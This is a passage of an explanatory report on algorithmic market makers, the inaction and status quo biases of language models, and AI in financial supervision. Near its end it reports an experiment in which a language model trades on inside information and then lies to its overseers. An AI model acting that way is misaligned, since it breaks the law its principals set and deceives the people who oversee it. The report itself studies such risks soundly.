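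The other mechanism is over-pruning, in which an algorithm discards good strategies after bad luck. Aggressive trading has more variable results, so it is more likely to go through a bad run. The algorithm then stops using it and never corrects its estimate of the strategy's value, which is too low. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps using those strategies. Colliard's market makers failed to undercut each other for much the same reason. Over-pruning becomes stronger as noise trading increases, whereas noise weakens the price-trigger strategy.

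Dou and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a perfect cartel would earn. They measure price informativeness, how much the price reveals about the asset's value, as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In their simulations, the speculators earned more than they would under competition, while prices became less informative and further from the true value. If speculators respond half as strongly to what they know, informativeness falls by three quarters, because variance scales with the square of the response.

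One of the researchers explains in HKUST Business School Magazine that informed investors can profit by letting the market absorb their information gradually, without large immediate price movements. That could make a market look more stable while delaying warranted price changes.

### Whether this is collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Brown objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement and implies wrongdoing, whereas Dou and colleagues say their algorithms had no "agreement, communication, or intent".

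He has a point about the ordinary meaning of "collusion". Dou and colleagues deliberately define it by behaviour, as traders jointly earning more than they would under competition when any of them could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The word fits the price-trigger strategy fairly well, since the threat of lower profits keeps the traders from deviating, as it would in a cartel. It fits over-pruning less well, because those traders have merely failed to learn a better strategy, a result Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". The market makers in Colliard's main experiment could not have punished each other, because they had no memory of past prices, yet they still charged too much.

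The choice of word matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but prices are less informative whatever we call the cause. The absence of an agreement also doesn't establish the claim in Brown's headline that this is simply how markets work. Supporting that claim would require evidence that human traders with the same information hold back just as much.

### What a penalty on inventory does

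Designers of trading algorithms often add a penalty for risk, usually on inventory. Inventory is the stock of shares a market maker holds, which loses value if the price falls. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker with and without such a penalty in simulated ten-minute sessions. When the other traders placed orders at random and the algorithm could place only two lots at a time, the penalty cut the standard deviation of its profit from 8.20 to 2.81 and its average profit from 7.95 to 6.03. In the most difficult market, with 20 lots, the effects were much smaller.

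This penalty steadies the market maker's own results rather than the price. When the algorithm held a large stock, it placed more orders to sell than to buy. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, also found that algorithms with too much stock offered to sell at lower prices. In a panic, a market maker's stock grows as customers sell to it, so the penalty would encourage it to sell too, when stabilising the price would require it to keep buying.

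A stronger aversion to inventory can also widen the gap between buying and selling prices, though not reliably. The more averse type set a gap about 9.5% wider among algorithms with no private information about the asset's value, but the two types set almost identical gaps among those with such information.

In some markets, the cost of holding inventory can also pull the price towards a fixed level. The market maker in Dou's model weighs that cost against the error in its price, and it sets

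price = w × (price at which other investors take up the orders) + (1 − w) × (best estimate of the value).

Those other investors buy below the long-run average and sell above it, so the first of these prices stays near that average unless orders are large. The weight w is close to 1 when pricing errors count for little in the market maker's objective. The long-run average then acts much like the reference in the share-price damper, although nobody chose it as a target.

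Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin's main finding suggests that market makers themselves can lose when prices don't reflect new information. When informed traders made up only 1% of potential order flow, four market makers together lost an average of 1.18 per session. At 90%, they gained 14.92, though profits did not rise smoothly in between. In a sample session with few informed traders, the price stayed above the asset's true value for some time and then dropped sharply, causing all four to lose. With many informed traders, the price usually stayed within one or two minimum price steps of the true value.

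### Adding a stabilising goal

All these agents were rewarded for profit, some with a penalty for risk, and none was told to stabilise the market. The experiments show that a learning algorithm can keep an outdated price without that instruction, but they can't show how much a stabilising goal would add to this effect.

Researchers could find out by extending Colliard's market. At present the share's value changes at random with every customer, so there is no lasting change for the price to follow. The new version would need a value that stays the same for thousands of customers and occasionally shifts for good. Each algorithm would know its own last price, and its reward for each customer would be

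profit − λ × (price − last price)²,

where λ sets how much steadiness counts. Some algorithms would train with λ at zero and others with progressively higher values.

After training, the researchers would create a brief rush of buying without changing the share's value. In other runs, they would raise the value permanently, which would cause a rush of the same initial size. A good stabiliser would hold the price fairly steady in the first case and let it rise in the second. The researchers would mainly measure how long the price takes to move halfway to its new competitive level. The experiment should include falls in value as well as rises, given the asymmetry that Colliard and colleagues found. The researchers could also introduce a new market maker after the others had settled, and count how many customers it won.

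The form of the penalty may matter as much as its weight. With the formula above, cutting the price from 5 to 2 in one step incurs a penalty of 9λ, but doing it in 30 equal steps incurs only 0.3λ in total. This penalty should therefore slow a large change without preventing it. If the penalty applied instead to the distance from a fixed reference price of 5, charging 2 would incur 9λ for every customer, however long ago the share's value had changed.

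The design would need three comparison groups. The first would train only after the shift, to show what price a newcomer would choose. The second would have λ set to zero, because an algorithm that remembers its last price may learn price-trigger strategies even without a stabilising goal. The third would never stop experimenting and would include algorithms with λ at zero and at higher values. If only the algorithms with a stabilising goal adjusted slowly in this third group, the goal would be the likely cause. If none did, the delay in the other algorithms would come mainly from their having stopped trying other prices.

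## Tests of language models on inaction, defaults and policy choices

The simulated market makers learned everything from their profits, but a language model starts a job with dispositions from its training on human writing and from the later training that turns it into a chatbot. Researchers have mostly used written dilemmas to test whether these dispositions include a preference for inaction or existing arrangements, and a few have had models predict what a central bank will do.

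### The injured deer

Counting how often a model recommends doing nothing reveals little about bias, because doing nothing is often right. In a paired-frame test, the model gets the same situation twice, with the outcomes of acting and not acting swapped. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer lies badly injured in the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

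In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word before killing the deer, and the model is asked whether the driver should give it. If the model answers no, the deer goes on suffering. In the other version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver intervenes, and the model is asked whether the driver should intervene. If it answers no, the deer dies quickly. A model that answers no both times has recommended inaction with opposite results, so a settled view about the deer can't explain its answers. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, two yeses as action bias, and one of each as a consistent view.

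The test can't distinguish a model that avoids acting from one that tends to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. Researchers could separate the two by also asking, "Will you leave your friend to get on with it?", since inaction would then require a "yes".

A model with a pure status quo bias would pass the test. The deer is alive now, so the model would refuse to have it killed in one version and stop the friend in the other, and the test counts those answers as consistent. A stabiliser that blocked every change it could would likewise get a perfect score. A low rate of omission bias is therefore no evidence that a model will allow change.

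### Stronger than in people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, began by comparing models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Thirteen of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good, and in these the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. For example, the models were more likely to recommend leaving the law alone when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. That answer is consistent with both status quo bias and omission bias.

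Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the dilemmas and added everyday ones from Reddit. One type of dilemma involved somebody who hates a job that helps many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

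Cheung and colleagues also found a tendency to answer no, which can distort a paired-frame test. Rewording a question so that yes and no swapped meanings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find out where the biases came from, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. A version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. They conclude that chatbot training probably causes the biases. This is plausible, because developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who sees only the advice to leave the deer alone, or only the advice to let the friend proceed, may find it reasonable. The contradiction appears only when the two are compared. But the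 study tested only one family of models, and other developers train theirs differently.

### Thirteen models on 218 pairs

Lee and colleagues built a larger test, called OMIT. They started with 680 morally ambiguous scenarios and had GPT-5 write two versions of each. Another model then answered as five kinds of moral philosopher. The researchers kept the 218 pairs in which at least one "philosopher" consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. They tested eight models in the main experiment and five more in an appendix (marked with an asterisk below).

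The last column shows omission bias minus action bias. The subtraction is necessary because a model that answered yes or no at random would answer no twice in a quarter of pairs, despite having no bias towards inaction.

| Model | Omission bias (no twice) | Action bias (yes twice) | Lean towards inaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 44.1 |
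| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.6* | 25.2% | 2.3% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22.0% | 1.8% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 17.9% | 0.5% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 15.1 |
| Grok 4.3* | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o* | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 |

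Ten of the 13 models lean towards inaction, some heavily. Gemini 2.0 Flash leans towards intervening, which it recommended in both versions of nearly a quarter of the pairs. An operator who chose it for its low omission bias would get a model that tends to intervene unnecessarily.

These rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to bring out the bias. For the main eight models, average omission bias was about 30% on the chosen pairs and 17% on a random sample of all 657 usable pairs. For the five extra models, the averages were 16.6% and 7.5% respectively. None of the 13 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

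GPT-4o has the lowest omission bias in the table, yet it was one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues had earlier found a strong average bias towards inaction. The average may have hidden differences between the four, or GPT-4o may respond differently to the two sets of dilemmas. Question format may also explain the discrepancy. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up. A model's omission bias is probably better described as a range across formats than as a single number.

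If the lean towards inaction carries over from moral dilemmas to policy, its effect will depend on whether somebody has to act to end a measure or to keep it. Spain's grid operator planned to run extra gas plants until it was satisfied that the grid was safe, so the measure continues unless somebody ends it. A model that leans towards inaction would tend to let it continue. If the measure instead expired every six months unless renewed, the model would tend to let it expire. Designers who know about the bias can therefore choose a default that makes it less harmful, without having to remove the bias.

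### Whether reasoning removes the bias

In the main OMIT test, the models had to answer yes or no immediately, with no reasoning. Lee and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the same eight models.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
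| Give a tentative answer, argue the opposite, then answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step reduced omission bias in all eight models and, on average, removed the bias towards inaction. The models still gave contradictory answers in 28% of pairs, but they chose to act both times about as often as they chose to do nothing both times. Of the 517 cases of omission bias that the researchers could follow up, 270 became consistent, 174 still showed omission bias and 73 changed to action bias.

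Asking the model to imagine the default reversed nearly doubled the bias, even though this has the model run the paired test on itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that an unsure model that has to commit to a tentative answer will often choose inaction, then use its later reasoning to justify that choice. Stating a principle first reduced the bias in six of the eight models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it raised omission bias from 49% to 90%, so an operator would need to test any such prompt on the specific model in use.

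These results matter for newer systems because many of them reason before they answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the related tendency to pick an option because of its place in a list. It found GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 much more robust than smaller models, and models in a "thinking" mode almost immune. This success may not carry over to choices between acting and not acting, because an option's place in a list is plainly irrelevant, while people disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it.

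Some evidence suggests that reasoning models are more willing to act. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* posed the trolley problem to two models 1,000 times each. In this problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man in front of it, GPT-4o advised pushing him in 0% of its answers and o1-mini in 40.1%. But the questions were framed only so that acting saved more lives, so the results can't show whether o1-mini was more willing to act or more concerned about the number of deaths.

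Larger models also seem less prone to omission bias. In OMIT, the larger model showed less of it in each of the three model families tested at two sizes, and in the Llama family the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Lee and colleagues decline to call this a general law, since the models may also differ in their training. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that models' responses to tasks about economic preferences became more like people's as the models grew larger or more advanced. Since people tend to stick with what they have, models that imitate their preferences more closely could show more status quo bias, which could counteract the benefit of size.

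### Swapping the status quo

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for status quo bias by giving a model two options and marking one as the current arrangement, then moving the mark to the other option. A model that prefers whichever option is marked is biased, even if its reasons sound good each time. The test applies Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method to models.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, ran tests from that collection on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They grouped status quo bias with other biases of judgement, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Adding something that should trigger a bias moved the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, and about a fifth of the answers moved by more than 10 points. The averages cover 30 types of bias, so they don't show how strong status quo bias was by itself.

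Attempts to remove the biases of judgement went badly. Telling the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts made their answers slightly worse. Huang and colleagues also subtracted a pattern associated with biased answers from the models' internal activity. This reduced the biases of judgement by about 28%, but it lowered the Qwen model's score on unrelated benchmarks by 19 points. Subtracting a random pattern reduced the biases almost as much, so the method had probably not isolated the bias.

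Huang and colleagues think that such biases come from patterns in the training text, because different developers' models share them. Cheung and colleagues attribute omission bias to chatbot training. Both could be right, since they studied different biases, but the remedies differ because developers can change chatbot training much more easily than they can remove a pattern found in most human writing.

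The role an operator gives a model also affects how strongly it favours the status quo. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that models closely reproduced people's status quo bias when prompted to act like humans, and exaggerated it when prompted to act with biases. Telling a model to behave like an experienced regulator might similarly make it adopt a regulator's caution, though the study did not test this.

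*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's mental shortcuts often work, and suggests judging each one by its real-world results. A habit of leaving things alone could serve a power grid well in calm weather. For a stabiliser, the useful measure would compare how often the habit blocks a change that later proves warranted with how often it prevents a needless intervention.

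### Predicting an interest-rate committee

The tests closest to economic policy have models imitate the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate. At each meeting the committee can raise, lower or hold the rate, and holding it preserves the status quo.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a committee using several copies of GPT-4o. One copy estimates the odds of each decision from market prices, another drafts three policy options, and three "members" study economic data and reports, debate the options and vote. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024. For the other decision, it predicted the right direction but got the size of the change wrong by a quarter of a point.

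A rule that always predicted no change would have scored 56.25%, because the committee held the rate at nine of the 16 meetings. The same rule would have scored 65% over the two decades to 2024. The simulated committee did much better and predicted all seven changes, so it showed no sign of a fixed preference for holding the rate.

However, the test was easier than it looks, because the models were given the market's odds, which already reflect the forecasts of traders with money at stake. A more demanding baseline would follow those odds. GPT-4o's training data may also have covered some of the decisions. Hou and colleagues argue that their design limits this problem, but acknowledge that 16 meetings is a small sample.

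A harder test, in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025), gave a very different result. It used seven copies of GPT-4o-mini, some told to favour higher rates and some to favour lower ones. The models were given inflation, unemployment, the last two rate decisions and a summary of regional business conditions, but no market odds. The researchers picked 60 meetings at which the committee changed course, with 15 rises, 15 cuts and 30 holds. The prompt included a warning that holding is not always the best approach.

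The simulated committee still predicted a hold at 39 of the 60 meetings. It missed 19 of the 30 changes, including 11 of the 15 cuts, and was right 31 times in all, one more than a rule that always predicted a hold. It never predicted a rise when the real committee cut, or a cut when it raised. In its other ten errors, it predicted a change when the real committee held.

GPT-4o-mini's frequent predictions of a hold need not be a bias. Holds made up 65% of its predictions, the same as their share of real decisions from 2004 to 2024. The model may have learned accurately that committees usually hold, then applied this to a sample in which changes were unusually common. Predicting the most frequent outcome is a sensible way to forecast when the data are ambiguous.

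Debate pushed the models further towards holding. Of their 420 individual votes, 234 were for a hold before the debate and 296 were afterwards, with 79 votes moving to a hold and 17 moving away from one. Takano and colleagues conclude that debate lessens the tendency to hold, but hold votes rose in their own counts. Debate did improve the predictions somewhat. A likely reason for the shift is that a hold lies between a rise and a cut, so the two camps can agree on it most easily. An operator who replaced one AI adviser with a panel, hoping for more varied views, could end up with a more static policy.

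### Why predicting a committee differs from advising one

Central banks usually move in small steps. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of an urban economy run by language models, describes this with a standard formula:

new rate = ρ × last rate + (1 − ρ) × rate that a policy rule recommends.

Estimates of ρ for developed economies typically lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose ρ is 0.8, the current rate is 2%, and inflation has risen enough that the rule recommends 5%. The bank will set 2.6%, and if nothing else changes, it will have covered about half the distance to 5% after three decisions. This smoothing is the same as the share-price damper with a strength of 0.8 and the last rate as its reference.

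In this example, an accurate prediction is 2.6%, but good advice might be 5%, 3.5% or the same 2.6%. If the committee moves too slowly, a model predicts its decisions more accurately by copying that slowness. A high prediction score therefore does not show that a model gives good advice, and training a model to predict past decisions could teach it to repeat the mistakes in them.

Economists disagree about how much of central banks' gradualism in setting interest rates is deliberate. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) traces the dispute. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2002 that if central banks really moved so gradually, markets could forecast rates months ahead, which they can't. In his view, rates look sluggish because the shocks that banks respond to are long-lasting. In 2012 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found that the evidence strongly favoured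 deliberate smoothing, and that markets can fail to forecast rates for other reasons. Past rates would show much the same pattern in either case, so a model trained on them alone could mistake a response to lasting shocks for a policy of moving slowly.

To test a model's advice for status quo bias, researchers would need a comparison case with no status quo. They could give the model the same inflation and unemployment figures several times and ask what interest rate it recommends. In one version, a new central bank is choosing its first rate. In others, the current rate is 2% or 4%. Some difference between the answers would be reasonable because sudden changes can be harmful, so the prompt should state how much harm a change would do. If the advice stayed closer to the current rate than that harm justified, the model would have a status quo bias. Another version could separate this from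 omission bias by having a rise to 4% take effect the next day unless the committee cancelled it.

The same kind of swap could test whether models favour established firms, which none of these experiments measures. Suppose two companies, A and B, bid to run a city's buses, and a model has to recommend one. Researchers would tell the model in one version that A runs the buses now, and in the other that B does. Both companies would need equally long and successful records elsewhere, because a proven record is a fair reason to prefer an incumbent. A model that recommended whichever company already had the contract would be protecting incumbents, even if it gave a sensible reason each time.

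Deference to precedent is harder to test, because judges often have to follow earlier rulings. Researchers could ask a model acting as a judge to decide the same case with no precedent, with a precedent for one side and with a precedent for the other. Its answers should change to some extent, so researchers would have to compare the size of the change with what the law requires. For instance, they could use binding precedents in some versions and non-binding ones in others. If a non-binding precedent changed the model's answers as much as a binding one, the model would be giving past decisions more weight than the law does.

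## Algorithms and AI already at work in markets and central banks

The answers language models gave in those tests did not move any money. In financial markets, algorithms have been setting real prices for about two decades, and firms have recently begun to use AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice. Most of these systems are run for profit. Central banks and regulators, whose job is to keep the financial system steady, have been slower to let machines make decisions.

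### Which price movements trading algorithms resist

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and many act as market makers. They seem to help on ordinary days. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, cite 2011 work by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld as evidence that algorithmic trading generally improves liquidity, the ability to trade quickly and cheaply without moving the price much.

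A liquid market could still resist warranted change, so it matters which price movements the algorithms oppose. Using Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan reported in 2014 that high-frequency traders as a group traded in the direction of permanent price changes and against temporary ones, even on the most volatile days. The share-price damper, by contrast, resists both kinds of change equally.

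That result came from orders in which the traders accepted someone else's price. Their own standing offers, the market-making part of the business, suffered from adverse selection. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at 100 when good news makes them worth 105. Until it sells out or withdraws the offer, buyers can get shares at 100, so the offer holds the price down. A profit-seeking firm has every reason to withdraw it within milliseconds, while a system told to limit volatility would have a reason to leave it in place.

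The 2014 findings concern price changes over a few seconds, so they can't show whether algorithms make prices a better guide to a company's prospects over months.

### The flash crash and later stress

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. An automated program had been selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

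Danielsson and Uthemann say trading algorithms contributed to the crash by withdrawing at the same time, citing a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun. The study's main finding, however, was that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. They continued to hold few contracts and soon sell what they bought. This helps when buyers and sellers roughly balance, but gives little support when almost everybody wants to sell. An algorithm can therefore steady prices during small movements and fail to do so during large ones without changing its behaviour.

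Danielsson and Uthemann note that high-frequency market makers struggle when several assets suffer shocks at once, citing a 2018 study by Brogaard and colleagues. In that study, high-frequency traders on average absorbed other people's orders when a single share moved sharply, but took more liquidity from the market than they supplied when several shares did so together.

When a market maker withdraws, the remaining orders set the price. It then neither suppresses a warranted fall nor protects the market in a panic.

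Markets had another test in the second half of 2026, when energy disruption, worries about government debt and changing expectations for AI companies caused sharp price swings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found that the market for British government bonds had worked well, with the gap between buying and selling prices within its historical range. French government bonds did worse. The Bank's market contacts suggested that hedge funds had added to the rise in French borrowing costs by selling bonds to reduce their debts. Investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell bonds for this reason whether or not they use algorithms.

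### Large firms and newcomers

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to strengthen the largest banks. These banks can afford the expensive computing, specialised staff and private data that a leading system needs, while medium-sized banks have to buy ready-made systems from a few suppliers. The largest banks' success then pays for further investment. Young financial technology companies can use cheap AI tools inventively, but they can't afford fully customised ones.

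This would protect incumbents even if the algorithms had no status quo bias, such as a preference for old banks over new ones. It is also a prediction, and some evidence on high-frequency trading is more encouraging. In 2019, Brogaard and Garriott published a study of Alpha, a new Canadian stock exchange that 11 high-frequency traders entered over four years. As more of them arrived, the gap between buying and selling prices on Alpha narrowed towards the gap on the larger Toronto exchange, which benefited customers. However, a young exchange is probably easier to enter than one where established firms already have the fastest connections.

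Authorities could add to the concentration by buying from the same suppliers as the banks. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) warn that an authority relying on the same AI as the firms it supervises might discover their shared weaknesses only after a crisis had begun. They recommend running several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data.

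### How much people have delegated

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of how firms use AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results for firms that completed the full survey:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
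| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The survey also counts firms rather than the money their agents control, so one large bank with an autonomous trading agent could matter more than dozens of small firms with autonomous office assistants.

Trading seems to remain mostly with people and older algorithms. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders also consider such agents a distant prospect, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, though they have an obvious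 interest in believing this. Small investors may get such agents sooner. Democrats on a US House committee have already questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission about agentic trading on retail platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

Central banks are interested in AI but cautious about it. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, said the Federal Reserve had been exploring AI in its own operations for some time. He also argued that central banks must adopt AI faster, according to Orrick's *Fed’s Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks* (2025). Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, lists likely benefits, including better estimates of the current state of the economy, more consistent supervision and faster analysis in a crisis.

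In all of these uses, AI informs a decision that a person makes. People also make the decisions on emergency lending, which central banks have traditionally preferred to handle case by case. But Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that AI can stay in an advisory role. As officials come to trust its advice, they may lose any other source of advice and have no alternative to accepting it. This dependence would also make the system hard, perhaps impossible, to switch off, because by then nobody might know how to supervise the banks without it or how the banks would behave once it was gone.

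### Why financial crises are hard to learn from

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to do well at everyday supervision, such as detecting fraud or checking a bank's risk management, because data are plentiful, the rules seldom change and mistakes do little damage. They have doubts about using it for macroprudential policy, which tries to protect the whole financial system.

The typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Suppose an AI recognises 90% of dangerous years and wrongly raises the alarm in 10% of safe ones. Over 43 years it would give about 0.9 correct alarms and 4.2 false ones, so more than four in five would be false. If each alarm led the authority to restrict new kinds of lending, most of those restrictions would hold back harmless change. Danielsson and Uthemann similarly say that monitoring every possible threat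 could sharply reduce desirable risk-taking.

Crises also differ in their details. On one account, the underlying weaknesses are always the same: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system too opaque for anyone to know who is in trouble. In 2008 the trouble came through risky American mortgages. Banks had packaged these into complicated products and kept the parts whose risks they modelled badly, and few people knew to look there until afterwards. An AI that learned from 2008 might watch mortgages closely and miss the next danger, or treat every unfamiliar product as a threat.

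Controlling a financial system is also harder than controlling a room's temperature with a thermostat, because firms may try to get round the controls. Suppose a regulator's AI finds that banks with large property loans fail more often, so the regulator caps such loans. Banks may then lend to investment funds that lend to property developers. The AI's measure improves, but the danger stays the same. Danielsson and Uthemann connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities use it for control.

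Nobody can state precisely in advance what objective an AI should pursue in a financial crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of preventing the failure of systemically important institutions, meaning firms whose collapse would endanger the rest. That goal is simple to state, but pursuing it affects the whole financial system, and political leaders decide what they want based on facts and interests that become visible only during the crisis. An AI that took the goal literally would protect incumbents almost by definition, because a large old bank counts as systemically important and the new bank that might replace it does not.

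Danielsson and Uthemann accept that human regulators face these difficulties too. The shortage of data may also be less severe than one country's record suggests, because the OECD has 38 members, and at the same rate they would have nearly one crisis a year between them. A modern language model can read the history of those crises and reason by analogy, as a human regulator does. But crises tend to strike many countries together, so they can't be treated as fully independent examples, and a model can't learn from history how the next finance minister will react. More data also wouldn't settle what the objective should be.

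### When everyone can leave quickly

Danielsson and Uthemann support their 2024 argument with a model of a financial panic. Each investor can stay or run (sell assets or withdraw money). Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ.

To an investor on the borderline between staying and running, every share of other investors running, from none to all, seems equally likely. If the system can survive the exit of a share θ of its investors, the chance of avoiding a crisis is then also θ. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, so it is worthwhile only if θb is greater than c, which puts the tipping point at θ = c/b. If c is half of b, the system is safe as long as it can survive the exit of half its investors.

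In reality some people who try to get out are too slow. Let p be the chance that a human succeeds, let AI investors always succeed, and let μ be the share of investors that are AI. The tipping point becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The tipping point is 0.30 with only human investors and 0.40 if half the investors are AI. A system that can survive the exit of 35% of its investors is therefore safe in the first case and in danger in the second. The difference arises because the AI investors are better at leaving, not because anyone has become greedier or more frightened.

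In the model, more accurate information leaves the tipping point where it is but removes the range around it in which some investors run and others stay. Fewer investors then run by mistake when the system is sound, but there is also nobody left to buy when it is unsound, because fewer stay by mistake. From this theory, Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will probably lower day-to-day volatility while making extreme events more likely. They do not measure this effect in market data.

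### Emergency loans without a human decision

If a panic can develop in minutes, a committee may meet too late to stop it. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that central banks commit in advance to lending facilities that start automatically. The commitment should also deter panics. If AI traders can predict that the central bank will step in once prices have dropped by a certain amount, they have no reason to adopt a strategy that pays only if prices drop further.

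Of current proposals, a facility like this comes closest to an AI-era stabiliser backed by public money, and it has the same weakness as the share-price damper. Suppose a bond is worth 100, panic is pushing its price towards 70, and the central bank automatically lends 90 to anyone who offers the bond as security. Holders no longer need to sell for less than 90, and the central bank gets its money back when the panic ends. Suppose instead that the bond's issuer is in serious trouble and the bond is worth only 80. The facility still lends 90, so holders can take the loan, fail to repay, and leave the central bank with a bond worth 80.

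In the second case the facility holds up a price that should fall and rescues the bond's current owners. An investor who had kept cash ready to buy at 80 gets nothing. Charging a high interest rate would discourage unnecessary borrowing. The central bank could also let the facility run automatically for a day, then require a human decision to continue it, which would give officials time to find out which case they were in.

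A known trigger may also be open to manipulation. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. If a 10% fall always brings support, AI traders might learn to cause one. He favours simple, robust rules over finely tuned ones, and thinks only genuine randomness would still keep markets uncertain about when support will come. A central bank could, for example, draw the trigger at random between 8% and 12%. Traders could still rely on help by the time the price had fallen 12%, but they could not know exactly how far they had to push it down.

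The other proposal is to link an authority's AI directly to the firms' AIs. The authority's system would query the firms' systems on how they would respond to a planned measure, combine the answers, send back the result and repeat the process until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England has run a slower exercise of this kind with people. This addresses the problem that markets react to their controller, because the authority could learn of the reaction before it acted.

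The answers might not be honest. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Firms would also have reason to exaggerate the harm from any measure that cost them money. The authority would hear mainly from firms that already have advanced AI, so a company that had not yet entered the market would have no say in a policy that might keep it out.

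### What officials warned about in 2026

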